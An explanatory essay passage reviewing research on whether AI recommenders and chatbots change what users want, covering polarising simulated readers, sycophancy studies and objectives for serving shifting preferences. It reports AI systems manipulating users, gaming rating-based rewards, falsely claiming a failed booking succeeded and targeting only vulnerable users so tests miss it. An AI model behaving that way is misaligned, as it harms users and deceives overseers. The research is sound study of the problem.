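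A system can change what someone wants without persuading her, as another of their examples shows. A human and a robot cook together in a video game, where each soup needs three onions in the pot and one plate. The human gets one point of enjoyment per soup if she likes delivering soups, and three if she likes handling onions. In the model, doing a job also makes her like it more. If she begins with no taste for onions, on a scale from 0 to 1, her liking rises to 0.5 after the first onion, 0.75 after the second and 0.875 after the third. The robot can therefore raise her total enjoyment by standing in front of the plates until she gives up and fetches onions. Nobody has trained a robot to do this, and the example assumes that the delay loses no points, but it shows that the robot would need to understand little about her to change her preferences.

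### Why a shorter horizon doesn't always remove the problem

From the table, limiting how far ahead the system looks seems like an easy remedy, and it does help in two ways. Influence that takes ten steps can't emerge in training that scores only five. Even when influence is possible, a short horizon may leave too little time for the later gains to make up for the early losses.

A short horizon does not prevent harmful influence when that influence is rewarded immediately. Suppose readers click an honest headline 60% of the time and a misleading one 80% of the time, but a misleading headline disillusions them so much that they click only 20% of whatever comes next. A system with a horizon of one step chooses the misleading headline because it gets more clicks. With a horizon of two, misleading readers at the first step yields at most 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0 expected clicks, while starting honestly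 and misleading them at the second step yields 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. If the system recalculates at every step with a horizon of two, it keeps postponing the misleading headline and never uses it. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons.

With a longer horizon, the system could then gain from some slower kind of influence, such as encouraging compulsive viewing. This case is hypothetical, but it means a designer can't find a safe horizon by considering one kind of influence at a time.

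Systems that optimize only one step ahead can also change people's preferences as a side effect. In 2022 simulations, Carroll and colleagues found that a recommender trained by reinforcement learning drove its users' preferences towards a single point, and that a one-step recommender did the same to a lesser degree. Under a randomly chosen feed, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction. The one-step system optimized only for the next click, so it wasn't shifting tastes to gain later ones. Tastes shifted because it kept recommending what users were most likely to click.

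Writers disagree about whether to call this an incentive. Tom Everitt and his colleagues reserve the word for cases where the system gets a higher reward by changing the person's preferences. Carroll's group uses it whenever every optimal policy leaves people with different preferences than they would have had if the system had done nothing. The broader usage includes accidental changes, which makes sense if the concern is what happens to users, but it requires defining "doing nothing" for a service that has to show people something.

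The problem can arise within a single chatbot answer, because people usually rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have changed them. In the example of X and Y, suppose the person rates the first period only after it has made her want Y. She gives it 0.9 instead of 0, so changing her preference scores higher than the 0.5 for leaving her alone, even with a horizon of one. This is roughly how Carroll and colleagues interpret the flattery found in chatbots trained on human ratings. An answer can also sway a rater by sounding authoritative or leaving out inconvenient information.

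### Fanatics, yes-men and simulated readers

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, discussed this worry before this mathematics was developed, in a post called *Optimisation in manipulating humans*. He argued that drugs, surgery or extreme propaganda could give a person almost any values, so we should expect an AI that is told to satisfy human preferences, and is able to alter humans, to give them whichever preferences it can satisfy best.

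Armstrong looked for a sign of this. Suppose we double every number for wanting X in the ten-period example. If the system can't affect what she wants, its behaviour stays the same, because supplying X is still the best it can do. If it can, leaving her alone now earns 10.0, more than the 8.1 for changing her, so leaving her alone becomes the best policy. Whether she ends up wanting X or Y then depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Armstrong's idea was that an honest process of learning preferences shouldn't be sensitive to that choice.

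He then found a case that the test misses. Instead of making her a fanatic about Y, the system might make her a yes-man who agrees to whatever it proposes. It could then propose whichever aim scores highest in the current units. Changing the units would change the proposal, but the system would still benefit from her agreement, so she would become a yes-man either way and the test would detect nothing wrong. The yes-man resembles the user of Forrester's desire machine, who wants everything that happens, and a system rewarded for satisfying wants would do best with such a user.

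The argument became more widely known when it was applied to recommender systems. Russell argued in 2019 that a recommender trained by reinforcement learning might choose items for their long-term effect on a user's interests and beliefs as well as for their present appeal. A year later, David Krueger and his colleagues noted that a system can also raise its score by changing who its users are. If people with unusual tastes leave and people who are easy to please join, average satisfaction rises even though nobody's preferences have changed.

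Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) set out the conditions more exactly in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. They trace a causal path from a recommendation to the user's interests, then to her later clicks, and then to the reward. "User tampering" is learnable if the system can affect her interests and would get more reward by doing so. A system exploits it only if, in at least one situation, its learned policy makes a different recommendation than it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on interests. The X and Y example establishes only that tampering can be learnable. Whether a system exploits it depends on what the system tries in training.

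They tested this with five simulated readers, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and gave each reader 30 recommendations. For each recommendation, the program chose an article from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The strongly left-wing reader clicked 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Studies of social media have reported that articles from the opposing side push people further towards their own side, and Kasirzadeh and Evans built this effect into the simulation. Each opposing article raised a partisan reader's chance of clicking articles she agreed with, up to a limit of 75%.

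The program used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the total future reward of each action in each situation and corrects the estimates as results come in. Its only inputs were the articles it had recommended and the ones the reader had clicked. With left-wing readers, it used roughly the first quarter of the session to learn what they liked. In the second quarter it recommended mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, and in the second half mostly left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing readers. With the centrist, whom recommendations couldn't polarise, it followed his existing taste. The same pattern appeared after each retraining and with four readers who weren't included in training.

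Giving up clicks in the second quarter can raise the total because the program can gain more clicks later. A strongly left-wing reader who got only left-wing articles would click about 12 of the 30. If the program shifted her preferences as far as possible, the last 15 articles alone would bring 11.25 clicks.

Yet a much cruder program did about as well by recommending at random for the first ten articles and then sticking with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this more concerning, since their program kept learning to polarise readers when a harmless policy would have earned a similar reward. The crude program wasn't entirely harmless, though, because about a third of its random choices came from the opposing side and polarised readers a little too. The result also depends on an effect that the experimenters built in. It shows that an ordinary learning method will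 discover such an effect without anyone pointing it out, but it is little evidence of how strong the effect is among real readers or whether a commercial system would find it.

### What the record can't show

Suppose a service changes a user's preferences in this way and its engineers later look at the data. For months she clicked on X. Then the service began showing her Y, which she ignored for a week and has since clicked on 90% of the time. She may have tried Y and discovered that she liked it, or the service may have made her like it. Both explanations fit the data, and *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) adds a third, that the service has taught her to behave in ways that raise its score.

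Collecting more of the same data doesn't help. By Bayes' rule, each new observation multiplies the odds between two explanations by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. Both explanations give another click on Y a probability of 0.9, so after *n* more clicks

new odds = old odds × (0.9/0.9)<sup>*n*</sup> = old odds

An engineer who began by thinking the explanations equally likely would still think so after a million clicks.

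Further data does help when people who have behaved alike want different things. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one because she cares about politics and the other because his friends are in the photographs. She is more likely than he is to click on an article about national politics. But a woman who discovered Y and a woman whom the service led to like Y now want the same thing, so there may be no article to which they would respond differently.

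The engineers could instead run an experiment in which they hide Y from a random half of their users. If that half went on wanting X while the other half came to want Y, the engineers would know that showing people Y had changed what they wanted. They still wouldn't know whether the change came from discovery or from something worse, since people also have to come across Y to discover that they like it. The engineers might then withdraw Y and see whether the wish for it faded. But a lasting wish wouldn't show that people had discovered a liking for Y, because habits and addictions can last for years and the effects of Arneson's pill never fade.

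Even a person's current preferences are hard to infer from behaviour. Clicks depend on what else was on the page, so a person may click on Y more often because the alternatives have got worse. People also act against their preferences. Franklin and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) that, without assumptions about how people ought to behave, observation can't reveal both what someone prefers and how rationally she pursues it. A recommender would wrongly infer that Quinn's man who turns on every radio he finds loves radio.

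Carroll and colleagues (2022) supply some of the missing assumptions. They assume that they know how a person's preferences at a given moment determine her choice from a list. They then train a neural network on past lists and choices to estimate her preferences at each step, and to predict how these would change under a recommender nobody has used yet. In simulations, the network predicted the changes almost as well as a calculation that used the true rules. With real users, it would need records from a variety of past recommenders, and if the assumption about how people choose were wrong, it could infer a change in what they want that never happened. Even with an accurate forecast, the engineers would know only that her taste was going to move towards Y.

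A service can't solve this problem by ignoring every change in a user's preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe a user who becomes interested in politics of her own accord and clicks on the few political articles she gets. If the service relied on its old estimate of her preferences, it would keep showing her almost none. To serve her well, it has to treat her new clicks as evidence of what she now wants, but it would then treat clicks it had induced as the same kind of evidence.

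Knowing exactly what people want and how each action would change it would not be enough either. Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is tired and on the couch while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. When tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has exercised, she rates nudges at +100, including any she might get when she is next tired. These numbers are the same as Bob's, so a rule that used only the numbers would have to treat the two alike. Yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana, at least sometimes, and would want Bob's feed to leave him alone.

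## Have AI systems been found to change what people want?

Bob and Diana are invented, and so are the readers whom Kasirzadeh and Evans polarised. Other researchers have studied real people, mostly chatbot users, and many of them were different in some way afterwards. It is harder to show that their desires had changed and that the chatbot was the cause.

A convincing study would compare people who used the system with similar people who didn't, preferably assigned at random. It would measure what both groups wanted before and after, and again some months later, to distinguish lasting changes from passing moods. The hardest part would be showing that a basic desire had changed, and not just a belief about how to satisfy it. If a chatbot told a commuter that the bus was now quicker than the train, a questionnaire would show a new preference for the bus, even if all the commuter had ever wanted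 was a quick journey.

### Answers that change by themselves

People's stated preferences vary even when nobody is trying to influence them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney, given facts such as how many children each patient had and how long each had waited. The 404 people whose answers they analysed completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, and six of these pairs came up twice in every session, with the details shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats.

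On average, people changed their answer to the same pair of patients between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when nearly all the facts favoured one patient. Some of the inconsistency was probably inattention, but some people also seemed to change how they decided. When the researchers fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session, models from sessions further apart were slightly less similar. A system trained on the first session got steadily worse at predicting the later choices of the least consistent people.

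Some participants came to rely on fewer facts. They may have been tired or have worked out what they thought mattered. Keswani and colleagues couldn't tell which from the choices alone. They argue that a system should follow such a change if the person has reconsidered, but not if they have stopped paying attention.

Suppose these people had talked to an AI adviser between sessions and 15% of their answers had then changed. The same share might have changed without the adviser. Random changes go in different directions and mostly cancel out in a large group, so a shift in the group's average is better evidence of influence than a count of changed answers. But news can also shift an average, so the researchers would still need a comparison group.

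### Training a chatbot on simulated users

In the earliest of the chatbot experiments, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a chatbot would learn from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). They started with a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely, and had other language models, rather than people, play the users and rate its answers. They retrained the chatbot on the rated conversations and repeated the process several times. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and strongly agreeing with users' political views, however extreme.

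In another setting, users asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users tended to give bad ratings when told about the error. Without being instructed to, the chatbot learned to earn better ratings by claiming that it had made the booking or by talking users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Talking users out of the trip resembles the fable in which the fox decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, except that here the chatbot prompts the change of mind. A user who no longer wants to travel has no unmet desire to complain about.

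In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The researchers stipulated that users who went ahead would enjoy it and then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. As in the model with X and Y, the system gained from what users did after it had influenced them, but the researchers had built in that gain and call the set-up unrealistic.

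We can't tell from simulated users how many real people would reward a chatbot for behaving like this, but even a small number may be enough. When only 2% of users were open to such influence, the chatbot learned to recognise them from hints about their character and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Tests on ordinary users could easily miss this. Williams and colleagues tried adding safety examples to the training and using another model to filter out bad conversations. Each helped in some settings, but in others the chatbot ended up manipulating users more subtly.

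In a later, milder case, OpenAI withdrew an update in April 2025 that had made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The episode suggests that real users' ratings can push a chatbot in the direction the simulations predicted, but it doesn't show whether the flattery changed what anybody wanted.

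### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

The best evidence about wanting comes from a randomised experiment in Britain. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of one chatbot, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. They set the warmth precisely by adding a pattern of numbers to the model's internal activity, which also kept users from changing the warmth through conversation. About 2,000 adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 had a single session and answered questions roughly a month later.

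Psychologists distinguish liking something (enjoying it) from wanting it (being motivated to seek it out). People usually like what they want, but not always, as in some addictions. At the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the difference had fallen to 4 points, because people had tired a little of the warm versions and had grown to like the cold ones more.

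By contrast, people who had talked to a warm version became more attached. They were about 6 points sadder when each week's conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month. At the end, after adjusting for their answers at the start, they also rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek companionship from AI in future than people who had talked to a cold version. A single session with a warm version made no detectable difference to this rating a month later.

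Because people were randomly assigned to different versions of the chatbot, we can be fairly confident that its manner caused these differences. But the researchers measured them while the conversations were still going on or had just ended, so we don't know whether they lasted. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose access, and some of it may have been ordinary regret that something familiar was ending. The question about future companionship also asked what people expected to do. Someone who expects to talk to a chatbot when she is lonely may only want to be less lonely, in which case she has found a new way to satisfy a desire she already had.

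Kirk and colleagues also looked at individuals and found that liking and wanting rose together for 45% of participants. For 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers regard as a sign of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people who talk to a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person will show this pattern. On Heathwood's view that only genuine attraction counts, satisfying a want that has lost its appeal does a person little or no good, but the simple score would count it in full. Participants' emotional and social health was no better with the warm versions than with the cold ones.

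A wish for a chatbot's company is easy to satisfy because the chatbot is always available, so the warm versions may have given people a new desire of the kind that proactive and reactive views disagree about. To match the cellist's case, that desire would also have to replace one that was harder to satisfy, such as a wish for closer friends. The researchers asked people how lonely they were and how much contact they had with others, and found no difference between the warm and cold versions. Neither question measured how much company people wanted, and someone who had stopped wanting friends might even report being less lonely.

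People in romantic relationships with chatbots describe something closer to the cellist's change. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), young adults said they became more invested because their AI companion was always available, took little effort, and spared them the guilt of burdening other people. They talked to it more often and for longer, and began to imagine a future with it. The study had no comparison group or record of what they wanted beforehand, so we can't tell whether the companion led them to want an undemanding partner or they already wanted one. Many also felt ashamed because they thought other people looked down on such relationships, so their growing involvement doesn't show that they fully endorsed it.

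### Flattery and the wish to make up

Chatbots can also affect what people intend to do about their existing relationships. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or one that disagreed more readily. After eight rounds, those who had talked to the flattering chatbot thought they had been more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise try to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in a second experiment, in which 804 people read an invented conflict and a single reply.

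A later version of this work, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), covers three experiments with 2,405 people and also found that a single conversation made them less willing to repair a conflict. The 11 leading chatbots it surveyed endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did.

A person who decides not to apologise has, in one way, made her life easier, because she no longer needs her friend to forgive her. But her basic desires may not have changed. If she has always wanted to treat her friends fairly, and the chatbot persuades her that she did, she will see no reason to apologise. The flattering chatbot also mentioned the other person and his point of view less often, which would change her beliefs about the quarrel but not how much she cared about him. The researchers asked participants about their intentions straight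 after the conversation, so some may have changed their minds by the next day.

The ratings are more directly relevant to the incentive. Participants rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the chatbot more, and were more inclined to use it again. So the answers that changed their judgement also got higher ratings, and a company that trained its chatbot on those ratings would get more flattery. The change in judgement may not have caused the higher ratings, since participants might have enjoyed being agreed with even if their opinion of the quarrel had stayed the same.

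### Persuasion that mostly wears off

We know more about how long effects last when a chatbot tries to persuade people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people in total. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

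Across the first two experiments, the AI systems raised agreement by about 14 points more than the unrelated chat did. Champion debaters, who had researched the issues and stood to win up to £1,000, raised it by about 8. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems still had a small effect among those who replied, 1.9 points, down from 12.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

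In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence. When participants could donate again four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect.

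These results probably reflect changes in beliefs more than in basic desires. The AI systems did best by packing conversations with claims, and a typical conversation contained about 37 that a fact-checker could assess. Their advantage over the best-prepared debaters disappeared when the researchers limited them to human speed and length. In the donation experiment, the AI system had instructions to explain what a gift would achieve. Somebody who already cared about children's welfare could learn from this that giving was a good way to promote it. But she might also have come to believe something false, because inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones and participants could hardly tell them apart.

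If changes in what people want fade, a system would have less incentive to cause them, though perhaps not much less. In the example of X and Y, the new want had to last only two periods for the change to be worthwhile. If an opinion fades over several months, a service that people use every day can renew it many times. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise suggest that the practical effect of AI persuasion may depend on how often people talk to the AI.

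Experiments with social media feeds last longer than a single conversation, but they too have mostly measured opinions. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) switched a random group of Facebook and Instagram users to feeds that showed the newest posts first. Over three months around the 2020 American election, these users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and their hostility towards the other party did not detectably change. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to show 1,256 users of X more or fewer posts expressing hostility to political opponents. After ten days, users who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about 2 points colder. Neither experiment shows whether feeds give people tastes that are easier to satisfy.

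### Looking for influence in ordinary conversations

Experiments don't show how often any of this happens in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated tools to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week of December 2025. The researchers, some of whom worked at Anthropic, looked for conversations that might lead users to believe false things, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. They use "values" to mean the deeper principles that guide a person across many situations, which are closer to basic desires than anything the other studies measured.

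Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the chatbot might seriously distort someone's view of reality, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at around 8%. Some users asked the chatbot whether their partner was abusive or whether they themselves were in the wrong, and accepted its answer. Others had it write their messages to people they were dating.

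Signs that a user had actually acted against their own values appeared in 0.018% of all conversations. Some users had sent a message the chatbot wrote and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048%. The researchers found no case in this sample of a user actually making a value judgement that wasn't their own.

That last result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the method could detect such a case only if the user recognised the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation. It would have missed Arneson, who loves television after taking his pill and would thank the chatbot that had recommended it. The study also looked at each conversation separately, with no record of what the user had cared about a month earlier and no comparison with similar people who hadn't used Claude. Sharma and colleagues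 therefore describe most of what they found as a potential for influence.

They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for influence got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which users had come to believe something false. Conversations in which users seemed to have judged or acted against their own values got a thumbs-up less often. This makes sense if people mark a chatbot down only for influence they notice. But the people who rate conversations aren't typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer.

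Such ratings don't have to shape the next chatbot. The researchers tested a preference model, which is used in training to predict which answers people will prefer. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers gave it 360 prompts designed to get a chatbot to take over a user's judgement, and had it score up to 32 answers to each. Picking the highest-scoring answers made such behaviour neither much more nor much less common. This is a better result than users' raw ratings would lead us to expect, but the preference model still did little to discourage the behaviour.

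### From influence to easier desires

The table compares the chatbot studies, along with the study of ordinary drift, by the evidence that a convincing study would need.

| Study | Comparison group | Measured before and after | Did the effect last? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keswani and colleagues | None, since nobody tried to influence people | Yes, repeatedly | Followed for up to two weeks | Choices between patients |
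| Williams and colleagues | The chatbot before training | Simulated users only | Not tested | Simulated users' decisions |
| Kirk and colleagues | Yes, randomised | Yes, for the intention to seek AI companionship | Not tested after the four weeks | Attachment and intentions |
| *The Arc of Artificial Romance* | None | No, users looked back | Unknown | Users' own accounts of their involvement |
| Cheng and colleagues | Yes, randomised | Afterwards only | Not tested | Judgements and intentions |
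| Hackenburg and colleagues, policy | Yes, randomised | Yes | Slightly, after 5–10 months | Opinions |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, donations | Yes, randomised | Donations afterwards only | Not detectably, after 4.5 months | A choice |
| Sharma and colleagues | None | No | Unknown | Signs of false beliefs and regretted actions |

A system can learn to change people's desires only if its behaviour affects what they want, the change raises its score, and training then reinforces the behaviour that caused the change. The experiments with real people support a weaker version of the first condition. Chatbots changed people's beliefs, intentions and feelings of attachment, but only the attachment looks much like a new basic desire, and even that might have been a means to feeling less lonely.

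On the second step, the experiments with flattery and the ratings of Claude both found that people often approve of answers that may be swaying them, but neither shows that people approve because they were swayed. To test this, researchers could ask people to rate the same answer before and after it has had time to influence them, or ask one group to rate it immediately and another a week later.

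Only simulations show a system going through all three steps. OpenAI's flattering update comes closest in practice, because the company trained it partly on real users' ratings. But people already like flattery, so a chatbot trained this way can learn to flatter them without changing what they want.

None of these studies shows that an AI system made real people's desires easier to satisfy. The chatbot that talked simulated travellers out of their trips came close, but the travellers were language models, and a trip is often a means to something else. The nearest result in people is the greater interest in AI companionship after a month with a warm chatbot. To find out whether this change was like the cellist's, researchers would have to ask people how much they wanted human company for its own sake, both before the month and long after it.

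## Which preferences should a system serve when it can change them?

Suppose researchers asked those questions and found that a month with a warm chatbot left people wanting less human company. The firm behind the chatbot would still have to decide whether to serve the wishes its users arrived with or the ones they have now. Ordinary requests can raise the same problem. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse if she asks for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. If engineers had trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it might have spent the time between the two requests soothing her worries about her health, because Alice is easier to satisfy once she stops worrying.

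Their 2024 paper compares eight objectives, which are rules for deciding which ratings a system should add up when it can change the person who gives them. The table applies each objective to the woman who wants X, which the system can supply half the time. One period of Y would make her want Y instead, and the system can supply Y more reliably. There are ten steps, *θ*<sub>*t*</sub> is her state of mind at step *t*, and *R*<sub>*θ*</sub> is the value she puts on a step when she is in state *θ*.

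| Objective | What the system maximises | Leave her wanting X | Make her want Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Sum of *R*<sub>*θ*<sub>*t*</sub></sub>, by her preferences at each step | 5.0 | 8.1 |
| Final | Sum of *R*<sub>*θ*<sub>*H*</sub></sub>, by her preferences at the end | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| Initial | Sum of *R*<sub>*θ*<sub>0</sub></sub>, by her preferences at the start | 5.0 | 0 |
| Natural shifts | Sum, over steps and states *θ*, of P(*θ*<sub>*t*</sub> = *θ* if the system does nothing) × *R*<sub>*θ*</sub> | 5.0 | 0 |
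| Constrained real-time | Sum of *R*<sub>*θ*<sub>*t*</sub></sub>, using only policies under which her preferences develop as they would if the system did nothing | 5.0 | Not allowed |
| Myopic | *R*<sub>*θ*<sub>*t*</sub></sub> for the next step alone | 0.5 | 0 |
| Privileged | Sum of *R*<sub>*θ*\*</sub>, for one state *θ*\* that the designer picks | 5.0 if *θ*\* wants X, 0 if it wants Y | 0 if *θ*\* wants X, 9.0 if it wants Y |
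| ParetoUD | No single sum: every state she could reach must rate the policy at least as high as doing nothing | Allowed | Not allowed, if "doing nothing" means supplying X |

### Counting the preferences people come to have

The real-time objective rates each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment. It can favour a change that she opposes both before and after it happens. Carroll and colleagues imagine someone who normally rates being left alone at 5 and interference at 0. Interference puts her in a state where she rates being left alone at 25 and interference at 20. She prefers being left alone by the same margin in both states. Over ten steps, leaving her alone scores 50, while interfering at every step but the last scores 0 + (8 × 20) + 25 = 185, so the system interferes. A defender could reply that she is happier that way, but this follows only if a rating of 20 in one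 state is worth more than a rating of 5 in the other. That comparison needs a shared scale, as Pettigrew's averages did.

The final objective relies on hindsight. This seems sensible because people often understand an experience better once it is over, but by then the system has also influenced who they are. The woman who has come to want Y gives the system credit even for the first period, which she disliked at the time, and this raises the total from 8.1 to 9.0. The problem is worse for Bob, whose feed can turn him into a conspiracy theorist. With real-time ratings, converting him scores higher than leaving him alone only over three or more steps, but with final ratings it does so after one. This is because the converted Bob looks back on that step and gives it +100, against 10 for leaving him alone.

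A stranger failure involves Derek, an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one and would rate each period of that life at −10. A system that maximises his final rating pushes him into poetry and keeps him there until the last step. Then it stops encouraging him, his old ambition returns, and he looks back with approval on years he hated at the time.

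### Holding on to earlier preferences

A system that serves only a person's initial preferences seems to have no reason to change them, but it may have a reason to prevent them from changing. The initial objective protects the woman who wants X, and it protects Bob if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he already believes in them when the system learns what he wants, it will keep him believing, and will try to draw him back if he begins to doubt. Asking him again every few months may not help, since a believer will ask for more of the same. Carroll and colleagues describe a milder case, in which a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie wants while he still approves of his own unhealthy habits of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those habits after he would otherwise have begun to question them.

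Their cooking game, in which doing a job makes the player like it more, shows how far a system might go to prevent a change in preferences. A player with no interest in handling onions might pick one up as she wanders across the kitchen and drop it in a pot on her way back. She would then like the job a little, though it counts for nothing by her initial preferences. A robot that serves those initial preferences does better if it blocks her path.

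The initial objective can also cause a change. A system following it would make Derek a poet, because he wanted that at the start, and would keep him one however unhappy he became.

Growing up is the most familiar case in which initial preferences are the wrong guide. Suppose a sixteen-year-old student wants thrillers (X) but will want Russian novels (Y) from the sixth of ten periods onwards, even without the system's help. The system could supply thrillers throughout, switch to Russian novels when her taste changes, or supply Russian novels from the start, which would change her taste after one period.

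| Whose ratings count | Thrillers throughout | Switch when she changes | Change her at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Real-time | 2.5 | 7.0 | 8.1 |
| Final | 0 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| Natural shifts | 2.5 | 7.0 | 4.5 |

If the system serves her initial preferences, it should keep giving her thrillers for five periods in which she no longer wants them. If it serves her real-time or final preferences, it should speed up the change in her tastes. Only the natural-shifts objective has the system wait for her tastes to change on their own and then follow them, which is probably what most parents and librarians would do.

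Suppose instead that this student would have read thrillers all her life if nobody had pressed *Anna Karenina* on her. Russian novels are then worth nothing to her by the preferences she would have had without the system, so the system never suggests one. A system with the natural-shifts objective won't pursue any improvement that a person wouldn't have reached without help, although that may be the main reason to use a tutor. The objective doesn't help Derek either. He would go on wanting to be a poet if the system did nothing, so by the preferences he would have had, the system should make him one.

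A designer might avoid these problems by choosing the right preferences directly, as the privileged objective requires. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that we should aim at what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Nobody is in that state, so a system can't ask people what they would want in it, and someone has to decide for them. A wrong choice can be as bad as the final objective. For example, if the designer decides that the woman ought to want Y, changing her scores 9.0. Even if the designer chooses correctly, the person may not stay in the chosen state, because satisfying those preferences can require turning her into someone else, as it does with Derek.

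### Objectives that avoid influence

Carroll and colleagues add two objectives of their own. Under one of them, constrained real-time, the system may maximise a person's moment-to-moment satisfaction, but only if her preferences develop exactly as they would have without it. This prevents the harm to Bob and Derek, but it also rules out almost anything a person might learn from, since even a good book recommendation changes what its reader wants to read next.

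The other is ParetoUD (UD is short for "unambiguous desirability"). It allows influence as long as the person would rate the result at least as high as doing nothing, in every state of mind they could reach. Among the policies that pass this test, the system picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy would be rated higher in one state of mind without being rated lower in another. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would rate staying undecided as the worst outcome whether still undecided, a cook or a teacher, so the system may talk Taylor into either career.

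People whose possible selves disagree get much less help. When Diana is tired on the couch, she rates a nudge to exercise at −100, so her trainer may never nudge her, no matter how grateful she would be afterwards.

ParetoUD also depends heavily on what "doing nothing" means. If it means continuing to supply X, the woman who wants X rates inaction at 5.0 and a switch to Y at 0, so the objective forbids the switch. If it means supplying nothing, both of her possible selves rate inaction at 0. Ten periods of Y then score 0 by her present preferences and 9.0 by the new ones. Neither score is lower than inaction's, and no other policy scores higher by the new preferences, so the objective permits the switch. It also permits ten periods of X, and doesn't choose between the two. A music service that has always played something has no obvious way to do nothing, so by defining the term its designers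 would in effect choose whether to permit the change.

A system with the myopic objective leaves the woman alone, since a first period of Y earns nothing. But it still shows the misleading headlines that get a click now but reduce trust later. It also starts Derek on poetry, because he wants the encouragement while he is still ambitious and the system ignores how he will feel afterwards.

### How much of this is proved

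Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either permits influence that people wouldn't want or is too cautious to be of much use. They support this mainly with examples, which can prove that an objective sometimes fails but not how often it would fail in a real service. Their one general theorem covers only the real-time objective in a simple class of cases, and no theorem rules out a better objective beyond these eight.

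Deciding what counts as failure also takes judgement. Carroll and colleagues work out what each objective recommends in five small examples and mark the results as desirable, undesirable or hard to assess, noting that readers may disagree with their marks. Six of the objectives get at least one "undesirable". Constrained real-time and ParetoUD get none, mostly because they recommend doing nothing, which Carroll and colleagues mark as acceptable, even for Diana. The complaint that these two are too cautious therefore comes from thinking about tutors and therapists, whose clients pay them to have an influence, and not from the marks.

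They also argue more generally that any rule based only on the ratings must treat Bob and Diana alike, and so gets one of them wrong. This assumes that Diana's trainer should nudge her, which is a moral claim that someone can reject if they think she is entitled to her evening on the couch. The argument also applies only to rules that use the ratings alone, and a designer could record more about each case.

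Carroll and colleagues point out that people with no theory of which wishes take priority still manage to help friends whose wishes change. The researchers hope that AI systems could learn to make similarly acceptable compromises.

### Learning that the system can't steer

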